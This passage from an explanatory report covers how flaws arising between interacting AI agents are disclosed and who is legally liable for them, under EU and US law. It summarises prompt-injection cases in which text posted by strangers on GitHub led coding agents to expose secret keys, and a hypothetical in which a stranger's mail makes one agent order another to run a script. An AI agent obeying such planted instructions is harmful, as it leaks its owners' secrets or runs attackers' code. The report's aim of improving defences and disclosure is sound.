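The companies in the DNS and processor cases agreed that they had a problem before they argued about dates and secrecy. Someone who finds an interaction flaw may not get that agreement, because each vendor may reply that its product works as designed. In the mail example, a stranger's mail makes agent A order agent B to run a script. Someone who discovers this flaw would normally write to the two vendors first, and turn to a coordinator if they refuse to act.

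### What the vendors' policies cover

A vendor that wants reports usually publishes a disclosure policy, which explains where to send them and what finders may test. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for such policies at 264 AI vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market-research company. They searched bug bounty platforms, the web and each vendor's site. They collected 168 policies and studied earlier versions of those that mentioned AI.

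The other 96 vendors, or 36%, had no channel for reports at all. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 8% gave little more than an e-mail address. Only 18% of the vendors mentioned AI risks. The researchers sorted the vendors into three profiles:

| Profile | Vendors | What a finder can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | The policy explains which AI flaws the vendor accepts, or where else to send them |
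| Silent | 115 (44%) | The policy does not mention AI, so the vendor may or may not accept the report |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | There is no channel, or the vendor refuses reports about AI |

"Restrictive" is a harsh name for the last group, because only seven of its members refuse AI reports. A policy that doesn't mention AI isn't a refusal. The code editor Cursor had such a policy, yet its maker fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run code.

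The wording of a report probably affects whether a vendor accepts it. Policies accepted flaws in data access or authorisation every time they mentioned them, prompt injection in 10 of 14 mentions, and *jailbreaks*, which get a model to break its safety rules, in only 3 of 11. The finder should therefore start by writing that a stranger can run code on a customer's server, and explain the prompt injection afterwards. But seven vendors exclude attacks that result from a model's expected behaviour, which is how A's vendor would describe this one.

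These figures cover policies up to August 2025, and some vendors have probably updated theirs since. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a newer but much smaller survey of twelve systems for reporting AI flaws. Four belonged to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and each accepted reports only about its owner's products. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same flaw.

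Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on another vendor's model forward relevant reports to that vendor. This would help when a finder reports a flaw to an application's maker but the fault lies in the underlying model. In the mail example, neither vendor builds on the other's model, so the recommendation does not cover forwarding the report to B's vendor if A's vendor rejects it.

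### One technique, three bounties

The security researcher Aonan Guan used the vendors' channels to report a technique that worked on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. All three agents automate jobs for software projects on GitHub, where strangers can often post comments and problem reports. Guan put instructions in such text, and the agents exposed secret keys or access tokens.

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how each company responded. Anthropic received the report in October 2025, raised the severity from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100 in November. It also revised the security advice in its documentation. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first replied that this was a known issue it couldn't reproduce, but paid $500 in March 2026. Google paid an undisclosed sum. At the time of the article, none of the three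 had published an advisory or assigned a CVE ID, so customers on old versions had no warning.

Anthropic and Google each had a flaw of their own to fix, although this looks like an interaction flaw because their agents needed GitHub to deliver the stranger's text. Both vendors built these agents to read GitHub projects, and neither intended them to publish their owners' keys. Each vendor paid for the report. Even so, Guan had to approach three companies separately, and nobody was responsible for warning the makers of similar agents or telling users that three competing products shared a weakness.

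Vendors responded more openly to a later set of findings. Underhill (2026) reports in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* that the security company Novee presented new attacks in August 2026 that also began with text a stranger posted on GitHub. Anthropic released several patches and assigned CVE-2026-54316. Google rated the severity of its flaw 10.0 and changed what its agent trusts when it runs unattended. OpenAI tightened its automated jobs and documented that agents should not trust a certain instruction file.

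These were different findings, so they do not make up for the missing advisories on Guan's. Novee had attacked the vendors' own projects, where the vendors could have lost their keys. That may have encouraged the stronger response, and the same motive may have applied when Google repaired the repository of its agent-building kit.

### Does one vendor's permission cover a test on another's product?

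Testing someone else's system can break computer-crime laws or the vendor's terms of use. Many policies therefore include a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against finders who follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and in 18% of the others.

A vendor can give up only its own claims. A's vendor can let the finder send hostile mail to A, but it can't give permission to make B run a script. The finder would also need permission from B's vendor, and from the firm if the test touched its live systems.

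The percentages imply that about 54 of the 264 vendors, or one in five, offer a safe harbour. If vendors were paired at random, both would offer one in about 4% of pairs. The real share is probably higher for well-known products, because makers of large models have the most complete policies and many other products connect to those models. It may be lower for the small extensions that people add to an agent, if their developers have no policy.

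US Justice Department policy gives security researchers some further protection. Under the policy, federal prosecutors should not charge people under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research, according to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) by the law firm K&L Gates. But companies can still sue, state laws still apply, and another administration could change the policy.

Finders can reduce the risk by testing on their own machines and accounts, which is possible with two coding agents on one laptop. But if B runs only on its vendor's servers, nobody can test the pair without sending hostile input to those servers. B's vendor could remove most of the uncertainty by extending its safe harbour to tests that reach B through another product, as long as finders use only their own accounts and data.

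### What CERT/CC can do when the vendors refuse

A coordinator such as CERT/CC can open a case without knowing which vendor is at fault, so it suits an interaction flaw better than a vendor's own form does. CERT/CC can examine the report, identify the vendors involved and bring them into a shared case on its online platform, VINCE. It can then help them agree on a disclosure date, and it can publish a note with each vendor's position. CERT/CC is part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which also has a response team for AI incidents.

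In 2025 CERT/CC handled the disclosure of two jailbreaks that affected most of the large AI companies. Its note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), reports that each jailbreak worked with almost the same wording on many vendors' models. CERT/CC notified five vendors on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published the note on 25 April. The first five therefore had 50 days' notice and X had 17.

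Of the seven vendors listed in the note, only DeepSeek has a public statement there. It called the first problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by that jailbreak, although the note also names DeepSeek among the services where the jailbreak worked. According to the summary, various vendors had sent statements and changed their services, so the individual entries may understate what they did.

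Each model failed on its own, so this was not an interaction flaw. CERT/CC would still have the same powers in the mail example. It could ensure both vendors had the same report and publish without their consent, but it could not force either to respond or change its product.

Outsiders can't easily judge how many more cases CERT/CC could take. It published 15 notes between 7 August and 16 September 2026, or about one every three days. Several concerned AI software, including a Hugging Face library that many developers use to run models. This count does not show how many reports arrived or how many people were available to handle them.

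CERT/CC also has a new source of reports. In July 2026 the White House (2026) announced *Gold Eagle*, a clearinghouse in which government and industry use AI to find flaws and decide which to repair first. According to K&L Gates, Gold Eagle passes selected reports to VINCE for disclosure. It should also speed up the initial sorting of reports in VINCE, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

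Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported in August that experts were sceptical of the government's promises but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an article from the law firm Wiley, quotes the acting head of CISA on the need for "ruthless prioritization". An interaction flaw could do badly in this kind of sorting, because if neither vendor admits the flaw, there is no patch to prioritise. Gold Eagle could still send out useful advice, such as disconnecting the two agents or requiring approval between them.

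### Where FIRST's guidelines would put the flaw

FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) deals specifically with cases that involve several vendors. It sorts them into five "use cases" according to how events unfold, and none describes a flaw that needs two products to exist:

| Use case | Situation | Would it fit the mail example? |
|---|---|---|
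| 0 | There is no vulnerability | Only if both vendors are right |
| 1 | A vulnerability affects no users | Only before anyone has connected the agents |
| 2 | The parties coordinate a fix and then publish | Yes, if at least one vendor cooperates |
| 3 | Somebody publishes a limited warning before the fix | Possibly, to alert firms that use both agents |
| 4 | Details or attacks become public before the vendor knows | Not if the finder has told both vendors |

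Applying Use Case 3 to an interaction flaw would need care, because FIRST allows an early warning to name the vulnerable product but not to hint at the method of attack. Naming the two products would already be a hint, since an attacker would know which connection to examine.

Use Case 2 has eight variants describing what can go wrong. One concerns poor communication between a vendor and the companies that build on its product. Another concerns *peer vendors*, which implement the same technology or use the same component. In a third, the finder tells one vendor about a faulty component but not the others that use it. In these variants the vendors share a flaw, whereas A and B each contribute a different part of one.

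The finder's problem is closest to the variant in which a vendor does not repair a reported flaw. One cause FIRST lists is that the vendor does not consider the report a vulnerability. In that variant, FIRST advises the vendor to publish a statement explaining why it has not made a fix. FIRST also counts a change to documentation as remediation, so by its definition ServiceNow remediated the problem with its agents when it clarified its manual.

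One of FIRST's examples looks more like an interaction flaw than its category suggests. CGI is an old convention by which a web server hands a visitor's request to another program. The server copies each labelled line of the request into a setting whose name begins with "HTTP_". Many programs separately use a setting called "HTTP_PROXY" to find the machine through which to send their own web traffic. A visitor who added a line labelled "Proxy" could therefore set "HTTP_PROXY" and divert that traffic. The server and the program each followed an established convention, and a change to either could stop the attack.

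The *httpoxy* flaw was first found in 2001 and rediscovered many times. FIRST records that a broad investigation began only in 2016, after someone found an exploit in use, and led to 14 CVE IDs. FIRST presents the case as a failure of communication between peer vendors. Better communication would have helped, but someone also had to notice that two reasonable conventions used the same name.

### Keeping a disputed case open

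A coordinator has to keep a case going even if the vendors disagree about whether there is a flaw. In 2022, Allen Householder of CERT/CC proposed a protocol for organising this, called *Vultron*. Each participant separately tracks the report through stages such as received, valid or invalid, accepted or deferred, and closed. The participants should all agree on the embargo's stage, such as proposed, active or ended. Vultron also tracks whether each vendor has a fix and whether the public or attackers know of the flaw.

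In the mail example, A's vendor could mark the report invalid while B's vendor accepted it and began work on a fix. The coordinator could keep both informed until B's fix was ready, without first settling their disagreement. This might have helped in the mail-server case, where Cisco denied that there was a flaw.

Vultron needs some adjustment for a flaw that one vendor can fix alone. If B's change protected the firm, A's record would still show no fix indefinitely, so the coordinator would have to note that B's fix was enough. And if both vendors mark the report invalid, Vultron records the deadlock but doesn't resolve it, so the finder and the coordinator would have to decide whether to publish.

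### What EU law requires

FIRST's guidelines and Vultron are voluntary. So are the best practices that American, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies issued in July 2026, which Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* mentions. But the European Union has written parts of the process into law.

Article 12 of NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, requires every member state to name a national response team as coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. The team acts as an intermediary between the finder and the vendor if either asks. Its tasks include finding the companies concerned, negotiating disclosure dates and managing flaws that affect several organisations. It must let finders report anonymously, and it works with its counterparts in other member states when a flaw could have serious effects there.

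The finder in the mail example could therefore go to a public body with a legal duty to help, even if neither vendor has a disclosure policy. The duty covers flaws that affect several organisations, which seems broad enough to include one between A and B. But Article 12 makes the coordinator a go-between and gives it no power to order a vendor to change its product.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other countermeasure becomes available. These reports go to a national coordinator and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform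 affected users.

A flaw that only researchers have demonstrated does not trigger this duty. Even if criminals used the mail attack on a real firm, the vendors of A and B might not have to report it. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness of a product, and each vendor could argue that its own product has none. A national authority might reject that argument, because A passes on strangers' orders and B carries them out, so a cautious vendor would report the flaw anyway.

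The Act also requires a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its product to tell whoever makes or maintains the component, and to share any repair it has written. This rule takes effect on 11 December 2027, with most of the Act. It should help with bugs in shared code, such as a kit for building MCP servers. It probably won't help with the mail example, because the firm bought A and B separately and connected them, so A is not a component of B.

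From the same date, manufacturers must have a disclosure policy and a contact address for reports. That should leave fewer AI vendors with no way to receive them, although the Act largely excludes software used only as an online service. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws, which would simplify reporting but would not determine which vendor owns a flaw.

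### Would a disclosure centre for AI help?

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and others, proposed a centre to handle AI flaws across all vendors, along with standard reports and legal protection for people who find flaws. The proposals grew out of a 2024 workshop, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

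In June 2026 Longpre, Zhu and colleagues presented *FLARE-AI*, a working version of one part of the plan. The free online form turns a finder's answers into a standard report and can send it to many organisations at once. They designed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only six answers are compulsory, and finders choose who receives the report. Their definition of a flaw covers any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to break a safety or security policy, and does not require the flaw to be in a single product.

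With FLARE-AI, the finder in the mail example could send the same report to both vendors and to CERT/CC in one step, if both vendors were available as recipients. Neither vendor could then close the matter by saying the flaw was the other's responsibility. According to Carnegie Mellon University, reports to CERT/CC arrive in VINCE, where staff review them and arrange disclosure if they think it justified. FLARE-AI only delivers reports. Its developers list flaws that spread through the AI supply chain as future work, and they have not yet measured whether the form speeds up repairs.

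Making reports easier to send could overwhelm the people who read them. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, writes that curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, ended its bug bounty on 1 February 2026 after a flood of reports that AI had largely invented. Later reports were much better, but they kept coming, often from several people about the same bug, and each still takes hours or days to assess. Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, estimates that AI has increased both useful and useless reports about tenfold. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* notes that the bounty platform HackerOne paused a programme for open-source software.

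A form that reaches many recipients can multiply the work of assessing a report. If assessment takes one day and ten organisations receive the report, they spend ten days between them unless they agree that one will assess it for all. A centre could assess it once for everyone, which a form alone cannot do.

Most of the cost would be staff. If each report took one person a day, fifty reports a week would occupy ten people full time, not counting negotiations with vendors. Éireann Leverett of FIRST, quoted in SecurityBrief, thinks the difficulty is now having the capacity to verify flaws and coordinate their disclosure, rather than finding them. CERT/CC already does this work with US government sponsorship, so a new centre would have to share CERT/CC's staff or find another source of money.

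Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, doubts that outside reports still deserve special treatment. Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, argues that maintainers and attackers can now find the same flaws by running AI models themselves, so reports no longer provide rare knowledge and embargoes protect less than they did.

This is persuasive for a single program whose code is public, but less so for an interaction flaw. A's vendor can search A's code thoroughly without learning what B will do with a task, and it may not have access to B. A finder who has run the two together knows something that neither vendor does. Valsorda's point about secrecy still holds, because an attacker can buy both products too.

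A centre would also create secrecy problems. A store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason FLARE-AI does not keep reports centrally. A newer risk, which Jeremy Stanley raised on the oss-sec mailing list (2026), is that developers who use public AI services to write fixes may feed embargoed details into future training data. If the flaw is between two AI vendors' products, one vendor's staff might paste the details into a competitor's model. Business contracts often forbid training on customers' data, but personal accounts may lack that protection.

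In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026) responds to the speed of AI by defending a human-run process that depends on trust. Interaction flaws support that view, because a model may find the flaw in minutes, but two companies still have to agree on which will change its product.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST CEO Calls for Global CVE Collaboration amid AI Vulnerability Tsunami*, FIRST's chief executive, Chris Gibson, proposes that AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI become CVE Numbering Authorities. That would spread the work of recording flaws among companies with the staff and tools to do it. It would also give more AI vendors the first chance to refuse an ID for a flaw they consider somebody else's.

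## Who is legally liable for the harm?

Courts can make a vendor pay for a loss, which none of the organisations that handle reports of security flaws can do. A vendor that expects to pay may repair a flaw it would otherwise call someone else's responsibility. Whether it does depends partly on how the law divides liability.

### How dividing the loss affects the repair

Suppose the flaw between the mail agent (A) and the code agent (B) will cause harm costing 100 if nobody fixes it. A's vendor can fix it for 10 and B's vendor for 40, and either fix is enough. It is cheapest for A's vendor to fix it.

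If neither vendor has to pay for the harm, neither gains by spending money on a fix, and their customers lose 100.

Now suppose a court would make each vendor pay half. Each would then rather pay for its own fix than lose 50, but would like it even better if the other vendor made the fix. If they don't negotiate, each has to guess what the other will do. Game theorists describe one possible result as a *mixed equilibrium*, in which each vendor makes the fix with some probability and neither can do better by changing its own probability:

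- A's vendor pays 10 if it makes the fix. If it waits, it pays 50 whenever B's vendor waits too. These costs are equal on average when B's vendor waits 20% of the time (50 × 0.2 = 10), so B's vendor makes the fix 80% of the time.
- B's vendor pays 40 if it makes the fix. Waiting costs it the same on average when A's vendor waits 80% of the time (50 × 0.8 = 40), so A's vendor makes the fix only 20% of the time.

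The chance that nobody fixes the flaw is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. A's vendor has the cheaper fix but makes it less often, because B's vendor will consider spending 40 only if A's vendor is very likely to do nothing.

| Who pays for the harm | What the vendors do | Average total cost of harm and fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither vendor | Neither fixes the flaw | 100 |
| Each pays half, and they guess | A's vendor fixes it 20% of the time, B's vendor 80% | 50 |
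| B's vendor pays it all | B's vendor fixes it | 40 |
| A's vendor pays it all | A's vendor fixes it | 10 |

An equal split can end better than this. If both vendors expect A's vendor to act, it will, and neither has a reason to do anything else. But they could just as easily settle on B's vendor, and nothing in an equal split helps them choose.

The table also shows that making the wrong vendor pay for all the harm can cost less than leaving two vendors to guess. This is true only while B's fix costs less than the harm. If the fix cost 120, B's vendor would rather pay 100 for the harm, unless it could pay A's vendor to make the cheaper fix.

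### The least-cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. Lawyers and economists call that party the *least-cost avoider*, which here is A's vendor.

A court has to identify the least-cost avoider, which is difficult because the vendors know their own costs and each has a reason to exaggerate them. The deployer may also have a cheap remedy. Suppose a firm can add an approval step between the agents for 0.5. If ten firms use the pair, they would spend 5 in total, half of what A's vendor would spend. If a thousand firms use it, they would spend 500, and A's vendor is again the least-cost avoider.

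The court doesn't need exact figures, however. If B's vendor expects to pay less than 40, it won't make the fix, and A's vendor knows this. A's vendor will then act if its share is more than 10. Any split that puts more than 60 on A's vendor therefore has the same result as making it pay everything.

In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested that courts ask the easier question of who was best placed to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the answer. In the calendar attack on Claude Desktop, this test points to Anthropic, because its software handled both the calendar entry and the command. The test is less helpful for agents A and B, because each vendor knows only its own half.

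Customers could also pay A's vendor for the fix. One customer facing the whole loss of 100 would pay 10 for it. But if a thousand customers each expect to lose 0.1, none of them will pay 10 alone, and organising a collection would be a nuisance. Liability matters most when such bargains are hard to make.

### What the new European law covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. The new directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful. The victim has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it.

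The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a correction made the start date one day earlier than in the original text.

Article 4 counts software as a product. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, this includes AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. Article 2 excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes an MCP server would therefore usually owe nothing, but a company that builds the server into a commercial product could be liable for its defects.

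Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a later modification or update may bring them under the new ones. The change has to be substantial. Unless a more specific safety rule applies, that means it must both alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee and create or increase a danger. An update that lets a mail agent give orders to other agents might qualify, but a routine patch probably wouldn't.

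### Why "it works as designed" is a weak defence in Europe

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer's own specification doesn't determine this, so a product can meet the conformity condition for an interaction flaw and still be legally defective.

Article 7(2)(d) requires a court to consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with the product in question, including by connecting them. A's vendor sells an agent that passes tasks to other agents, so it could foresee that one of them would run code. B's vendor sells an agent that takes orders from another agent, so it could foresee that the other agent might read mail from strangers. A court could therefore find both products defective.

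A court wouldn't have to find B defective. The effect of other products is only one of nine listed circumstances, and the court might decide that nobody can expect a code agent to question a caller its owner has approved. But B's vendor would have to argue about what safety people can expect, and could not simply show that B followed its manual. A warning in the manual wouldn't be enough either, because the European Union states in the recitals that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

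An interaction flaw may also appear long after a sale, when another vendor updates its product. Article 11 normally excuses a manufacturer that shows its product probably became defective only after it went on sale, but not if the defect comes from the lack of a safety update that was within the manufacturer's control. A vendor that can update its agent remotely might therefore be liable for failing to respond to a danger that another vendor's update created.

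Article 11 also excuses defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence will rarely help agent vendors, because the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, and Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988. A vendor might still succeed if the attack depended on truly new behaviour.

### Does one vendor answer for the other's product?

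A manufacturer is also liable for a defective component connected to its product within its control, which includes authorising or consenting to the connection. Under the recitals, however, a manufacturer doesn't consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid them. If the firm connects A to B on its own, A's vendor is therefore unlikely to be liable for a defect in B, though it remains liable for defects in A.

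Marketplaces are harder to classify. The recitals describe a smart television sold as including a video application that the buyer has to download from another company's website. The television's maker is liable alongside the application's maker. Someone harmed through a desktop extension could compare Anthropic's marketplace to the television example, because Anthropic lets users install the extensions with one click. Anthropic could reply that listing another developer's tool is only a recommendation.

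The firm that connects the agents might count as a manufacturer. Article 4 includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. Under Article 8, a person who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service is treated as its manufacturer. The directive doesn't specify whether two agents joined through their ordinary settings form a new product. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian software developer's guide to the law, Januschewsky (2026) takes the view that a business doesn't become a manufacturer merely by using AI internally. That seems right for a tax adviser who drafts letters with a chatbot, but less certain for a firm that builds an automated service from several agents.

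### Proof, and two vendors who blame each other

The victim of an interaction flaw rarely knows what happened inside either product. Under Article 9, someone with a plausible claim can ask a court to order a vendor to disclose relevant evidence. If the vendor doesn't, the court must presume that its product was defective.

The victim may still find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link because the case is so technical. The recitals give the example of having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Article 10(4) then requires the court to presume a defect, a causal link or both, whichever the victim can show is likely. This makes a case against A or B easier, though the vendor can rebut the presumption. The victim also still needs enough evidence to show that a particular product is likely to be defective.

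If both products are defective and both vendors are liable for the same damage, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable. The victim can collect the full amount from either one and doesn't have to work out their shares. This doesn't help a victim who can't show that either product was defective, because Article 12 applies only to companies that are already liable.

Under Article 13, the vendor also can't reduce what it owes by blaming the attacker or another third party. This weakens the defense that the deployer chose the configuration. If a deployer's agents harm one of its customers, the deployer is a third party to the customer's claim, so its mistakes don't reduce what a liable vendor owes. But if the victim personally connected the agents, a court may reduce the compensation for the victim's own carelessness.

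A vendor that has paid the victim can then seek a contribution from the other vendor under national law. How the cost is divided between them, rather than the victim's right to full payment, determines which vendor has a reason to make the fix. If judges routinely split the cost equally, the vendors must again guess which of them will make the fix. If judges put most of the cost on the vendor with the cheaper fix, they come close to Calabresi's rule.

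The directive permits one exception that could weaken this incentive. A manufacturer that uses a small software company's product as a component can agree not to seek repayment from that company. The agreement gives the small company less reason to check the component and the manufacturer more reason to do so.

### The losses that Europe leaves out

Only individuals, not companies, have a right to compensation under the directive, though an insurer or anyone else who takes over a person's claim can also bring it. Article 6 covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the destruction of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes, so a photographer could claim for the destruction of holiday pictures but not of client pictures.

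The directive's recitals also exclude *pure economic loss*, meaning financial loss that doesn't follow from an injury or damage to property or data. Privacy violations and leaked data don't support a claim on their own either. This is a serious gap for flaws between agents, because attacks that exploit them often copy confidential data, stop a business from operating or place unwanted orders.

People whose personal data leaks can still claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They can claim for financial and non-financial harm, from organisations that decide how to use the data or process it on another's behalf. In the mail example, a customer of the firm would probably claim against the firm first. The vendors might also be liable if they processed the data and broke their own obligations.

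The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers split over bringing back AI liability rules* (2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded a new law that October, while the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. That would hold the maker of an attacking model responsible, which is different from deciding who is liable when two ordinary products together let an attacker in.

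### How far national law has caught up

A directive works mainly through national laws, and many countries were slow to write them. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer 2026. Of the other 24 member states, twelve had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known public progress.

Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. Austria's draft reached parliament for consultation on 23 October, but according to Januschewsky, the government had still not introduced a bill by 4 December. Januschewsky nonetheless advises software makers to prepare as though the new rules already applied.

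A victim in a country that misses the deadline may have trouble suing a private company under the new rules, because a directive alone generally doesn't create duties between private parties. Courts still have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can.

The directive also aims for the same level of protection everywhere, but some differences will remain. Reed Smith notes that Finland will not let manufacturers argue in their defence that a defect was scientifically undiscoverable. Finland and Sweden have also proposed easier conditions for presuming a defect, and courts may eventually have to compare those conditions with the directive's wording.

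### Negligence in the United States

The United States has no equivalent federal law, so a victim would usually rely on state law. The most common claim is *negligence*. The victim must show that the vendor owed them reasonable care, failed to provide it and thereby caused a loss that the law recognises.

In a 1947 case, Judge Learned Hand set out a test for reasonable care, under which a person is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. In the invented example, the expected harm is 100, and a fix would have cost A's vendor 10 and B's vendor 40. A court that applied the test to each vendor separately would find both careless. But once A has been fixed, B's fix adds nothing, so the court has to compare the vendors to see that only one of them should have acted.

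In most states a jury can assign each party a percentage of the fault. It could split the fault equally, as in the example, or put more than 60% on A's vendor, which would give later vendors a clear reason to make the cheaper fix. But juries aren't asked to work out which split would have that effect, and they may care more about which vendor ignored a report.

Vendors may owe a duty of care to people who never bought anything from them. In a case over stolen files, a federal court in California found it plausible that the software company Accellion owed consumers such a duty, as Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Finds Plaintiffs Plausibly Alleged That Cloud Solution Company Owed* (2024) reports. The court allowed a negligence claim to continue without finding that Accellion had been careless.

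Victims who prove a vendor had a duty may still recover little. In the same litigation, a judge allowed class certification only for nominal damages (token sums) and later refused to broaden the certification, according to Law360's *Accellion Defeats Bid To Expand Classes In Data Breach Suit*. If victims can recover only $1 of a $100 loss, a vendor has no financial reason to spend $10 on a fix.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that others were at fault. A's vendor therefore couldn't blame A for choosing to pass on the stranger's request, but could still blame B's vendor or the firm.

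### The component parts doctrine

American victims can also sue over a defective product without proving carelessness, though courts have disagreed about when software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the maker of the chatbot application Character.AI proceed where they concerned the application's design.

The bigger obstacle to liability for an interaction flaw may be the *component parts doctrine*. The maker of a part generally isn't liable when someone else builds it into a dangerous product, unless the part itself was defective or the maker was substantially involved in the integration and that integration made the finished product defective. For example, the maker of a standard motor usually isn't responsible for a badly designed machine that contains it.

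B's vendor could argue that B is a sound part and that the firm designed the dangerous system. Anthropic made much the same argument when it told LayerX that users choose the tools and permissions. The argument is weaker if the vendor's engineers helped connect the agents, or if the vendors jointly built and promoted a ready-made connector.

In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), California's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to products that people use side by side. The court held that a manufacturer generally isn't liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or the manufacturer participated substantially in creating the harmful combination. These exceptions could matter for interaction flaws because both agents contribute to the attack. But the case concerned asbestos parts on warships, so it is uncertain how a court would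 apply it to software.

The US Supreme Court was somewhat more demanding in *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), a maritime case. It held that a manufacturer must warn users if its product needs another part to work, it has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to think users will realise this. Agent A can work without B, so a similar rule wouldn't cover it. Such a rule would be more likely to cover an agent that is useless until the customer adds outside tools. The European directive goes further, since courts consider foreseeable connections even if the product doesn't need them.

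### The economic loss rule

Businesses suing in American courts also face the *economic loss rule*, which generally bars negligence and product liability claims for purely financial losses. *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986) involved turbines that had damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court left such losses to contract law because commercial buyers can protect themselves through warranties and prices.

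If the stranger's script stops the firm from taking orders for a week, its lost sales are a financial loss, and the rule would probably prevent it from suing either vendor for negligence. If the script makes a machine overheat and burn down the workshop, the firm has suffered damage to other property and has a much better claim. Deleted records fall somewhere between the two, because courts differ on whether data is property.

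The rule makes some sense when a firm buys one product and negotiates one contract. It is less convincing for an interaction flaw. The firm could in theory have asked A's vendor to insure it against what B might do, but that vendor would have trouble setting a price without knowing B's internal workings.

### What the vendors' contracts say

Standard terms usually place the risk of connected products on the customer. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use made third-party services subject to those services' own terms and disclaimed responsibility for them. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms similarly disclaimed responsibility for losses from third-party content, services and integrations. Its commercial terms treated third-party features as outside its own services.

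Both companies also limited how much a consumer could recover. OpenAI's limit was the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid for the service over twelve months. Anthropic's was the greater of $100 and six months' payments. For someone paying $20 a month, the limit would be $240 from OpenAI and $120 from Anthropic.

Under these clauses, each vendor disclaims responsibility for the other's product, and the firm has no contract that covers the connection between the two products, which is where an interaction flaw occurs. The vendors usually have no contract with each other either, so neither has promised to respond if the other reports a problem.

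Under Article 15 of the European directive, a vendor can't use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person. The home user's $120 limit would therefore not apply to a claim for deleted family photographs. It might still apply to losses the directive doesn't cover, subject to other consumer laws.

Businesses can negotiate their contracts with vendors. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their agreements clearly assign responsibility for safety-related software and cybersecurity updates, and whether they give access to the information needed to defend a claim. A large firm could also name the other agent in the contract, so that the vendor can't later claim it didn't foresee the two being used together. A small firm that buys a subscription online will usually have to accept the terms or go without the product.

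### The theft of the Drift tokens

A theft in August 2025 shows how complicated lawsuits become when an attack passes through several companies. Salesloft makes Drift, an AI chat tool for business websites. Many companies had connected Drift to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. Thieves stole the login tokens that Drift used for these connections and used them to copy data from the Salesforce accounts. They also used Drift tokens to read e-mail in a small number of Google accounts.

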